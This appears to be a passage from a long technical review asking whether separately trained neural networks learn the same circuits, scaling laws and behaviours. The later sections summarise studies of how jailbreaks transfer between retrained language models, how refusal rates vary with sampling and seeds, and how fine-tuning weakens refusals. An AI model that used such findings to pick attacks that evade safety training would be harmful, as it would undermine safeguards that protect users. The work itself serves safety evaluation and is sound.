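To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score equal to the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, both score 0.87, which leaves only a small margin. A second circle, on which each unit is 150° instead of 30°, widens it. The correct answer still scores 1 on this circle, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. Trained networks typically use several such circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times you go round the circle when counting from 0 up to the modulus.

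When the modulus is prime, as it was in these experiments, the task favours no frequency over another. For example, multiplying every number by 3 keeps every sum correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but it changes the frequencies. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so neither labelling is easier to learn. The frequencies it learns therefore depend on chance factors such as the initial weights and which sums are in the training set.

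In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to other operations, including combining two reorderings of a set of objects. Each operation combines members of a mathematical group, which can be represented by matrices that multiply in the same way as the members combine. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. The researchers concluded that all their networks used methods from one family, based on these matrices, but that which matrices a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They described the evidence for universality as mixed.

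### One algorithm or several?

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) reported that small changes in a network's settings or initial weights could change which algorithm it learned. Some networks learned the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others learned the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

For 9 + 5, the average of (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25). This point lies at 210°, halfway between the two numbers, and doubling the angle gives 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2. But the point is only half as far from the centre as the original two. The scores for a candidate c are therefore

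Clock: cos(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

and the correct answer gets 1 from the Clock but only 0.5 from the Pizza. For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3, the average is at the centre and the Pizza score is zero for every candidate. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite at one frequency is usually not at another, so a Pizza network can rely on its other circles. The researchers could tell the algorithms apart by checking whether a network's scores depended on the difference between the two inputs. Transformers with ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and those with attention fixed to be uniform tended towards the Pizza.

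In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken and colleagues argue that these are not separate algorithms, and that all these networks carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies that the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. To add 9 and 5 modulo 12, for example, one can add their remainders separately. The number 9 has remainders 0 and 1, and 5 has remainders 2 and 1. The sums are 2 and 2, and the only number below 12 with those remainders is 2.

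A prime modulus has no smaller divisors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues find that each neuron instead responds to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers. Each frequency narrows the answer to one such set, and several frequencies together leave only one candidate. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same step.

| Description of the circuit | Same in separately trained networks? |
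|---|---|
| Several frequencies each narrow down the answer | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| How the network combines the two inputs | Varies between Clock, Pizza and other methods |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Varies with the seed |
| Which neurons handle each frequency | Varies with the seed |

The two sides agree about most of this table and disagree mainly about which row to call the algorithm. A description that leaves out enough detail, such as "adds the numbers", fits every successful network. An abstract description is useful only if it still predicts something. McCracken and colleagues' account predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and they confirmed this in trained networks. The account does not predict the effect of removing a particular frequency, which may damage one network but not its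 retrained copy.

### What a researcher can carry to a retrained copy

A general account of how a circuit works is the finding most likely to carry over to a separately trained network. Someone who has found an induction circuit in one transformer has good reason to look for one in a transformer of the same design trained from another seed, but will have to find its attention heads again. A list of individual neurons is much less likely to carry over. A search by correlation may find a convincing match for about one neuron in 20, and the proportion could be different in larger models.

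A feature's direction must be aligned between two networks before it can be compared. One can fit a rotation using text that both networks have processed, then check on different text whether the feature is active at the same points. Steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, and directions that control refusals also need alignment. McCann took three steering vectors from a Pythia network trained with one seed and added them unchanged to networks trained with other seeds. The vectors altered those networks' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they altered the original network's. McCann recommends rotating such vectors first, but this experiment did not test whether the rotated vectors would have the intended effect.

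Measurements of how much each component matters transfer less well between networks. McCann aligned pairs of bracket networks trained from different seeds and used the effect of removing each of ten components in one network to predict the effect in the other. The correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69, although the networks' outputs were nearly identical. Researchers who want to know which components a retrained network depends on should therefore repeat the removals.

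A failure to find a feature is the least transferable result. Even if an autoencoder with 32,768 features contains nothing that looks like deception, one trained on the same network with a different seed might. Comparing several autoencoders would show which features appear reliably, but a rare feature could be missing from all of them. Fine-tuned copies of a network are easier to study than networks retrained from scratch because they inherit the original's coordinates. McCann cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders usually transferred between a base model and its chat version with little or no further training.

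## Do training curves form universality classes, and which details move them?

Retraining a network can change many of its features and circuits but usually changes its loss very little. Loss also falls in a regular way as networks grow and train on more data. Universality in physics concerns similarly coarse quantities, so training curves are a natural place to look for universality classes among trained networks.

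### Exponents and prefactors

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI drew wide attention to these curves in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the computing power. The balance between width and depth mattered little over a wide range. A common form of the law for a network with N weights is

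L(N) = A/N^α + E

where α is the exponent, A is the prefactor, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the network gets.

The table shows three invented set-ups, with N in millions and E already subtracted.

| Set-up | Loss above E | 1 million weights | 100 million | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | N^(−0.25) | 1 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| Y | 0.8 × N^(−0.25) | 0.8 | 0.253 | 0.080 |
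| Z | N^(−0.3) | 1 | 0.251 | 0.063 |

X and Y share an exponent, and X needs about 2.4 times as many weights to match Y at every size. X and Z share a prefactor, and X needs 2.5 times as many weights to match Z at 100 million weights and 6.3 times as many at 10 billion. Y and Z are almost equal at 100 million weights, so an experiment at that size alone could not show whether a change improved the prefactor or the exponent.

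If training curves form universality classes, set-ups in the same class should share the exponent α but could have different prefactors, just as fluids share the exponent β but have different critical temperatures. If the optimiser is an irrelevant detail, changing it could change the prefactor but not α. Changing the data could change either, because in the renormalisation calculations of learning curves the exponent depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues fall.

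### Does the optimiser change the exponent?

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser, works on whole weight matrices and replaces each proposed update with the nearest matrix that has the same size in every direction. For example, an update with size 3 in one direction and 0.1 in another becomes one with size 1 in both, which the learning rate then scales.

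*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) fitted loss as a power law in compute for language models trained with AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon. All three exponents were about 0.05. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a chosen loss, and 2.01 times as much as the variant. Because the exponent is so small, the 1.55-fold difference in compute corresponds to a prefactor only 2.2% lower for Muon.

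If two optimisers share an exponent and a floor, the more efficient one should have the same advantage in computing power at every scale. But in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights and found that the advantage of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at the smallest size to 1.1 times at the largest. They also found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could make it twice as fast. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore produce a gap as large as those claimed for most new optimisers.

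Fitting exponents is also harder than it looks. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, carried out more than 250 training runs with five optimisers, on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion weights. They used the law

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens. Fitted separately, AdamW had α = 0.49 and E = 2.11, while Muon had α = 0.40 and E = 1.90. That looks like two different classes. But AdamW's prefactor A was 4,966 with an uncertainty of 4,612, because a higher exponent and a higher prefactor largely cancel over this range of sizes. For 300 million weights and 30 billion tokens, both sets of coefficients give a loss of roughly 2.55.

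Volkova and colleagues then kept the exponents from AdamW and fitted only a rescaling of N and D for each of the other optimisers. Muon behaved like AdamW with 2.08 times as much data on one family of models and 1.41 times as much on another, while the factor for N stayed close to 1. This shared law, fitted to models with fewer than a billion weights, predicted the losses of the 1.5-billion-weight models with less than half the error of the separate laws.

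Better prediction does not prove that the exponents are equal, because the shared law assumed they were. The shared law also fitted Muon's own runs less closely than the separate law did. The researchers' theory for a simple quadratic loss even suggests that the exponents differ, since a form of momentum adds 1 to the exponent for training time. They turn this into a change of prefactor only by assuming a suitable conversion between theoretical and measured losses.

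In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) report a clear change of exponent, but in a much simpler system. They train only the last layer of networks with 25 to 5,000 fixed random features, and they represent each optimiser by a rule for rescaling the gradient.

| How the data's eigenvalues fall | Gradient descent | Stand-in for AdamW | Stand-in for Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
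| k^(−1.25) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| k^(−2), which they consider typical of language | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| k^(−3) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Changing the data changes these exponents at least as much as changing the optimiser does. The gap between optimisers may come partly from stopping after 2,000 steps. If the features' eigenvalues fall as k^(−2), each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in pattern k by about 1 − 1.5/k², and each step of the Muon stand-in multiplies it by about 1 − 1.5/k. After 2,000 steps, gradient descent still has 74% of its error in pattern 100, and the Muon stand-in has almost none. Adding features then helps gradient descent very little, because 2,000 steps are too few for it to use them. With more examples than features, both methods would eventually reach the same solution. Ramani and Jain argue that the optimiser affects more than speed, but they trained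 no language models.

For language models up to about a billion weights, the difference between AdamW and Muon is mostly a change of prefactor. The exponents may also differ slightly. If anything, that difference would favour AdamW at large sizes, since Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage shrank as models grew.

### What the data change

One can avoid fitting a law to size or computing power by plotting one loss against another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, did this with more than 6,000 checkpoints. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on general text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. As a model trains, its checkpoints trace out a curve, which they fitted with

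L_test = K (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where K and κ are fitted constants and the two Es are irreducible losses. They then changed one ingredient, retrained from scratch, and checked whether the new model's checkpoints lay on the old curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, moved it a little. So did changing the architecture from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Model size, context length, learning rate, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule had almost no effect.

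The size of these effects is easiest to see in models of about 420 million weights after 8 billion tokens:

| Training data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
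| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same loss on general text, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Changing the architecture shifts the test loss by at most 0.16.

The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. More than 80% of the 0.74 comes from one test, MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the C4 model did better. On the easier of two sets of science questions, Llama and Mamba differed by 0.46 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, almost as much as the 0.52 difference between Llama on FineWeb-Edu and Llama on C4. Architecture therefore has a small effect on average but a larger one on some tests.

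In physical terms, the data would help determine the universality class, and most other choices would be irrelevant details. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may learn very similar representations from the same data, but leave the question open. Matching losses cannot show that they do, since the PolyPythias models had similar scores across seeds but disagreed on many individual answers. The experiment also provides little evidence about optimisers. Runs with Adam, the older method that AdamW modifies, mostly failed to converge, so the researchers left them out, and they did not try Muon.

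### One curve for every size

Scaling laws usually describe the loss at the end of training. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found a similar regularity throughout training. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million weights on small generated images and on records of chess games. Each model trained for its compute-optimal number of tokens t*, the number at which neither a larger model nor a longer run would have been a better use of the same computing power. They then rescaled each loss curve:

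ℓ(x) = [L(x t*) − E] / [L(t*) − E]

Here x is the fraction of training completed, so every rescaled curve ends at 1. For each task, all the models' curves fell almost exactly on top of one another, which physicists call a scaling collapse.

A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose the loss above E is 1/√t + 1/√p, for t tokens and p weights in suitable units. The compute-optimal choice is then t = p.

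| Weights | Tokens | Loss above E after a quarter of training | Loss above E at the end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1.33 |

The first two models make the same relative progress although their losses differ tenfold. The third trains too long for its size, and its curve no longer matches theirs.

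The curves also failed to collapse when Qiu and colleagues increased the chess models' tokens as p^1.2 instead of the optimal p^1.02. In a set of simpler networks, using one learning rate for all widths prevented the collapse, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost unchanged. A poor estimate of E also prevented it. The rescaled curves are therefore a sensitive test of whether a developer is scaling up a network properly.

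If the learning rate decays to zero, the rescaled loss curves of networks of different sizes agree more closely than the raw curves of same-size networks with different seeds do. The formula divides each run's loss by its own final loss, so a run that is 2% below average halfway through and still 2% below at the end has the same rescaled curve as an average run.

The collapse also holds for learning-rate schedules whose curves are not simple power laws. The researchers explain that the random choice of examples raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate and to the gradient noise. The noise is roughly proportional to the loss still to be removed. A schedule therefore multiplies this remaining loss by a factor that depends on how far training has progressed but hardly on model size, so the rescaled curves still agree.

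This is universality across sizes. Each learning-rate schedule has its own curve, and in the theory the curve's shape also depends on the exponents, which can vary with the data. In physics, this corresponds to comparing small and large samples of one material, whereas a universality class includes different materials. With a constant learning rate, the collapse can also be derived algebraically from the power laws, so it is not independent evidence of a fixed point. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead using the collapse to explain the power laws, much as renormalisation explained both universality and its exponents in physics.

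### Tuning a small network for a large one

Width is an important detail unless the learning rate changes with it. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. If a neuron has n inputs of size 1 and the weight changes all shift its total input in the same direction, that total changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, the change is about 1 for 1,000 inputs and 4 for 4,000, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network may make the wide one unstable.

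The maximal update parameterisation (μP) makes this change independent of width. It divides the learning rate for hidden layers by n, which gives 0.00025 in the wider network and brings the change back to 1. The random initial weights need a different rule, because their contributions partly cancel and their sum grows only as √n. These rules are meant to let every layer learn as fast as it can without becoming unstable as the width grows, and they allow hyperparameters to transfer from narrow networks to wide ones. Qiu and colleagues used μP for their collapse, and removing μP broke the collapse in the simpler networks.

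The underlying theory assumes that width grows while training length stays fixed. In practice, larger networks also train for longer, and small effects of finite width can build up until networks of different widths behave differently. Depth, batch size and weight decay need their own rules.

The right rule for scaling the learning rate with model size also depends on the optimiser. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) measured how the best learning rate falls as the number of weights P grows. For one architecture, the fitted exponents were −0.52 for the optimiser AdamW, −0.42 for Muon and about −0.62 for ADANA. A model a hundred times larger would need a learning rate about 11, 7 or 17 times smaller, respectively. The AdamW exponent is close to the −0.5 that μP predicts at fixed depth, where P grows as the square of the width. Other settings also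 transfer poorly between optimisers. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW.

### Universality classes before training

Theorists have defined universality classes in the full physical sense for networks with random weights. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin's book *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022) sorts activation functions, the operations that neurons apply to their inputs, by how a signal changes as it passes through many layers. In a very wide network without biases, tuned so that signals neither grow nor shrink exponentially, the mean square of the signal at layer ℓ is about 1/(2ℓ) for tanh and 1/ℓ for the sine function. These two functions belong to one class because the signal decays with the same exponent in both, and only the prefactor differs. ReLU belongs to another class because its signal stays the same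 size at every layer.

Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, studied how the difference between two inputs changes as they pass through a network. The two signals become more alike with depth if the random weights are small, but even similar inputs end up with very different signals if the weights are large. Once two signals are identical, they stay identical in all later layers. Physicists call this an absorbing state. Another example is an epidemic with nobody left infected, because it cannot restart.

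Let ρ be 1 minus the correlation between the two signals. At the boundary between the two regimes, in wide fully connected networks,

ρ ≈ 1/(κℓ)

where κ is a constant that depends on the activation function and on the scale of the weights and biases. For one tanh network κ is 0.233, so at layer 100 ρ is about 0.04. Tamai and colleagues derived the exponents for this case, and the curves for several activation functions collapsed onto one after rescaling.

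Convolutional networks with few channels behave differently because each neuron takes input only from its neighbours. Tamai and colleagues found that signals in these networks fit directed percolation, a class that includes simple models of liquid seeping through porous rock. Making the network ten times as deep divides ρ by 10 in the wide fully connected case, by about 2.8 in a two-dimensional convolutional network and by about 1.4 in a one-dimensional one. They took the exponents for the convolutional networks from physics and checked that these made the data collapse onto a single curve, choosing the critical weight scale to achieve the collapse. This evidence is therefore weaker than the derivation for wide networks.

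This is the closest neural networks come to the universality seen in magnets and fluids. They have a scale, a transition and known exponents, and changing the activation function within a class alters only constants. But these networks are untrained, and although two in the same class respond to inputs in statistically similar ways, they may or may not go on to learn the same features or end with the same loss.

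The theory's results about training depend on κ, which universality does not fix. For very wide networks with L layers, Tamai and colleagues show that the product κL must lie in a suitable range. If it is too small, the network barely distinguishes its inputs and learns slowly. If it is too large, the network treats all different inputs as equally unlike, so what it learns from one example applies no more to similar examples than to any others. Two networks with the same exponents can therefore differ in how well they handle new data because they have different values of κ.

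### Equal loss, different networks

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. When a loss has many minima, different optimisers can end at different ones, and the resulting networks may differ in ways the loss does not show.

Their main example compares Shampoo, which, like Muon, works on whole matrices, with AdamW and plain stochastic gradient descent. They trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels rearranged differently. For each of ten seeds, all three optimisers started from identical weights. The Shampoo networks retained more of what they had learned on the earlier versions, and their activations varied along fewer directions (lower effective rank). In a second test, they trained networks on pairs of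 digits in sequence, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Afterwards, the Adam network was accurate only on the last pair, while the Shampoo network kept some accuracy on earlier ones.

Language models show differences in rank as well. *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) measured how the rank of a transformer's internal activity grows with the width of its feed-forward layers. On one measure of rank, the growth exponent was at most 0.44 with AdamW and at least 0.80 with Muon, across all the learning rates for which the fit was reliable. Making the layers four times as wide would multiply the rank by at most about 1.8 with AdamW and at least 3 with Muon. The optimiser changes this exponent, although it hardly seems to change the exponent of the loss.

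These results don't support a simple rule. Pascanu and colleagues expected that optimisers which account for interactions between weights would produce compact, low-rank representations, and Shampoo did. But Muon, a close relative of Shampoo, produced higher rank than AdamW. The networks and tasks were very different, and either could explain the discrepancy.

Researchers also disagree about whether Muon's solutions are better. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) found that features learned with Muon were more robust to corrupted inputs and more useful for new tasks than those learned with Adam. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that Muon had trouble learning structure shared across tasks and may be prone to fitting spurious features. They attribute this to the order in which the network learns patterns. In a deep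 linear network with small initial weights, gradient descent learns strong patterns long before weak ones, so it passes through a series of simple solutions. Muon moves all directions equally, so it learns strong and weak patterns together, which saves time if the weak patterns are real but is harmful if they are accidents of the training set.

Few of these comparisons hold the loss fixed. Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and stopped each network when its own test error was lowest. If Muon reaches a lower loss than Adam in the same number of steps, its features might be better only because training has progressed further. To check this, researchers could train the same architecture on the same data with AdamW and Muon, using several seeds, and see whether both sets of checkpoints lie on one curve in a plot of one loss against another. They could then take pairs of checkpoints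 with equal loss and compare their ranks, their individual answers and their accuracy on corrupted inputs. Any difference larger than the one between two AdamW seeds would be an effect of the optimiser that the training curve does not show.

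## Does refusal behaviour survive a new training run?

A retrained model may refuse as often as the original but fail on different prompts. Many of those prompts are jailbreaks, harmful requests presented in a form meant to get around a model's safety training. In the preprint *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a jailbreak that works on one model also works on a second model with the same pretraining data and safety training.

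### Chance within a single model

Even without retraining, a model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, because it normally picks each token at random from a probability distribution. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

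The 20 attempts covered four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, a model always picks the most probable token. Labels still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature zero, partly because of rounding in the processors and partly because the judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Much of the instability involved partial compliance. When Larsen counted that as refusal, the average share of prompts with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

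Sampling one response per prompt is a poor way to compare two training runs, and it can make a model look safer than it is. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer.

### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues took their base models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a collection built to test how well results from small models predict which pretraining data will work best in larger ones. For each of the collection's 25 data recipes, they used three models of 1 billion weights, each pretrained with a different seed on 100 billion tokens.

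They then safety-trained two copies of each of these 75 base models, producing 150 models. Each copy trained first on worked examples, some of which showed refusals, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The two copies differed only in the order of the examples, which a second seed controlled.

Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. WildGuard, a judge model, classified which responses were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals. The researchers compared two models by correlating the models' failure rates across all the prompts. A high correlation means that the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models.

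With only 20 responses, a true failure rate of 50% will typically come out about 11 points too high or too low, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the measured correlation r:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two models. A model's reliability is the expected correlation between two separate sets of 20 responses from it. The researchers estimated this by comparing the model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones. On one data recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945, and models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930, which becomes 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

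### The run matters more than the data

The table gives the average corrected correlation for three kinds of pair. The last column gives its square, the share of the variation in one model's failure rates that the other model's rates predict.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 97% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 66% |
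| Neither | 0.779 | 61% |

Even models trained on different data with different seeds share 61% of the variance. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. A model from another run on the same data failed on them only about 7% less often than the first model, and a model trained on different data failed about 8% less often. Some of this agreement must come from the architecture and the safety training, which were the same for every model.

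Most of the difference comes from changing the pretraining run, which lowers the correlation by 0.173. Changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order in the table held for all 25 recipes. However, the recipes derive from five source datasets of mostly web text, so a very different corpus might have a larger effect.

Part of the agreement between models arises because some jailbreak formats are stronger than others and some requests are harder to refuse. The researchers removed these effects using 1,212 prompts that combine 91 formats with 300 requests. For example, if a model fails on half of these prompts overall, one format raises its failure rate by 20 points and one request lowers it by 10, the expected failure rate for that format and request together is 60%. If the actual rate is 85%, the remaining 25 points come from the particular combination. When the researchers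 compared only these remainders, the difference between the correlation for models from the same run and the correlation for models from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

These details are distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. For each run, the researchers took one of its two safety-trained models and looked for the closest match among the other versions from all 75 runs. They found the right run every time, and even with only 50 random prompts they found it 98% of the time. A similar test identified the right data recipe in 24 of 50 cases, compared with about two expected from guessing.

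For someone testing a model's safety, the most useful result may be how well a ranking of attacks carries over from one model to another. The attack format that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. Guessing among the 91 formats would be right about 1% of the time. When one format beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on the other model 2.2% of the time if both came from the same run and 25.3% of the time if they came from different runs.

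These comparisons measure the models' behaviour, so they don't show whether the models refuse by the same internal mechanism. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier studies traced refusal to a single direction or a small set of directions in a model's activations. Two models could share such a direction, after a suitable rotation of one model's activations, and still respond differently to the same prompt. If both refuse whenever the activation along that direction exceeds 0.5, and a prompt produces 0.6 in the first model and 0.4 in the second, only the first will refuse it.

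### Repeating a run from its own seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its own seed, with the same data and initial weights. The average correlation among the original and its two reruns was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. If the seed determined the outcome, the average should have been about 0.985, the correlation between models from a single run with this data recipe.

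The probable cause is rounding. Processors that work in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. For example, if one rounds to three significant digits after each addition, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right but 101 if one adds the two small numbers first. When the researchers ran the same training three times as a test, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is sensitive to tiny changes early on. By the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of runs with different seeds are from each other.

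The difference in hardware and software between the original model and the reruns explains little of their disagreement. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet correlated at only 0.851 with each other.

The reruns' small advantage of 0.030 over models from different seeds is uncertain, because it comes from one seed and one data recipe. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original and at 0.828 with models from the other two seeds, a difference of 0.011. On harmless prompts, the original and its reruns agreed with one another less (0.819) than models from different seeds did (0.851).

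The researchers also compared runs that shared only part of what the seed controls. Pairs with the same initial weights but a different data order had a correlation of 0.822, as did pairs with the same data order but different initial weights. Pairs that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823. Sharing one of the two therefore had no detectable effect, but the test could easily have missed a small one because it used only four base models. The standard errors that account for this are 0.04 to 0.05, larger than the full gain from repeating the seed.

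Safety training was much more repeatable than pretraining. When the researchers repeated it on the same base models with the same seeds, changing only how they divided the work among processors, the corrected correlation was 0.9999. This change alters rounding, which had a large effect over a whole pretraining run but almost none over safety training from a fixed base model.

Someone who wants to check a claim about a particular model's refusals therefore needs that model's weights, because repeating the pretraining from the published seed and data may produce a model with different weaknesses.

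### How often a model fails

The correlations don't measure how often a model fails overall. If one model fails on three prompts 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and another fails on the same prompts 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the correlation is 1 even though the second model's average failure rate is ten percentage points higher.

The data recipe matters much more for this average. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the safety-training seed. These shares are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the data recipe. Still, they fit the training-curve evidence from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that changing the data moved average test losses far more than most other changes did. The safety-training seed seems to raise or lower a model's failure rates but have little effect on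 which prompts work best.

The data recipes also differ little in absolute terms. Their average failure rates have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model's rate typically differs from its recipe's average by 3.44 points. If a researcher compares two recipes using one model of each, the difference between the recipes is therefore about as large as the error. In 23.4% of such comparisons, the model from the recipe with the higher six-model average had the lower failure rate.

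This is close to the expected result. If the true differences and the errors are both Gaussian and about equally large, the error reverses the order a quarter of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe cuts the typical error to 1.99 points, but by the same calculation, about 16% of comparisons would still be in the wrong order.

### The judge and the size of the models

WildGuard mistakes many refusals for failures. In a sample of responses from the 150 models, it counted 55% as failures, while human labellers counted 30%. This error matters most for the failure rates, and the researchers corrected for it before dividing up the variance in those rates.

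The judge's errors could also have inflated the correlations. Models from the same pretraining run write very similar responses, so the judge may make the same mistakes on both. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. The correlation based on their labels was 0.635 for models from the same run and 0.479 for models from separate runs. Both are lower than before because they use three responses per prompt and aren't corrected for noise. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real, but the human labels give only a rough estimate of its size.

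The models are also all small and from one family. On one data recipe, the difference between sharing a run and sharing only the data was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. This is too little evidence to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Replacing the safety examples with others from public datasets barely changed the difference, at 0.178 against 0.175.

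The safety training was also fairly weak. The first twelve models the researchers checked refused only 70% to 78% of harmful requests that used no jailbreak. A model that almost always refuses might have fewer weaknesses that depend on chance, or most of its few remaining weaknesses might depend on chance. Repeating the experiment with larger models would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues note that Madaan and colleagues used about 15,000 processor-hours to train each of their ten 7-billion-weight models.

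### Refusal after further training

Many developers fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on two ordinary instruction datasets. They used five seeds for each combination and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

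Fine-tuning substantially raised the share of requests that the models fulfilled in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference is probably sampling noise, but a researcher who used only one seed per method could easily mistake nine points for the benefit of a new safety technique.

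*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found smaller differences in a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Across three training recipes, changing the seed moved the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests by at most 2.3 points and the rate of needless refusals on one test by up to 8 points. Changing the training data had much larger effects than changing the seed.

Two models can also refuse equally often and then respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a model with 1 billion weights that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They pretrained each copy on another 500 million tokens, using a different source for each. One copy trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. They then gave all six the same instruction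 training, which included examples of refusals.

At that point the web and safety copies were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The researchers then trained both on pairs of better and worse answers. The web copy's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. When they instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the rates fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points, although both copies learned the arithmetic equally well. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse rather than become better at recognising harm.

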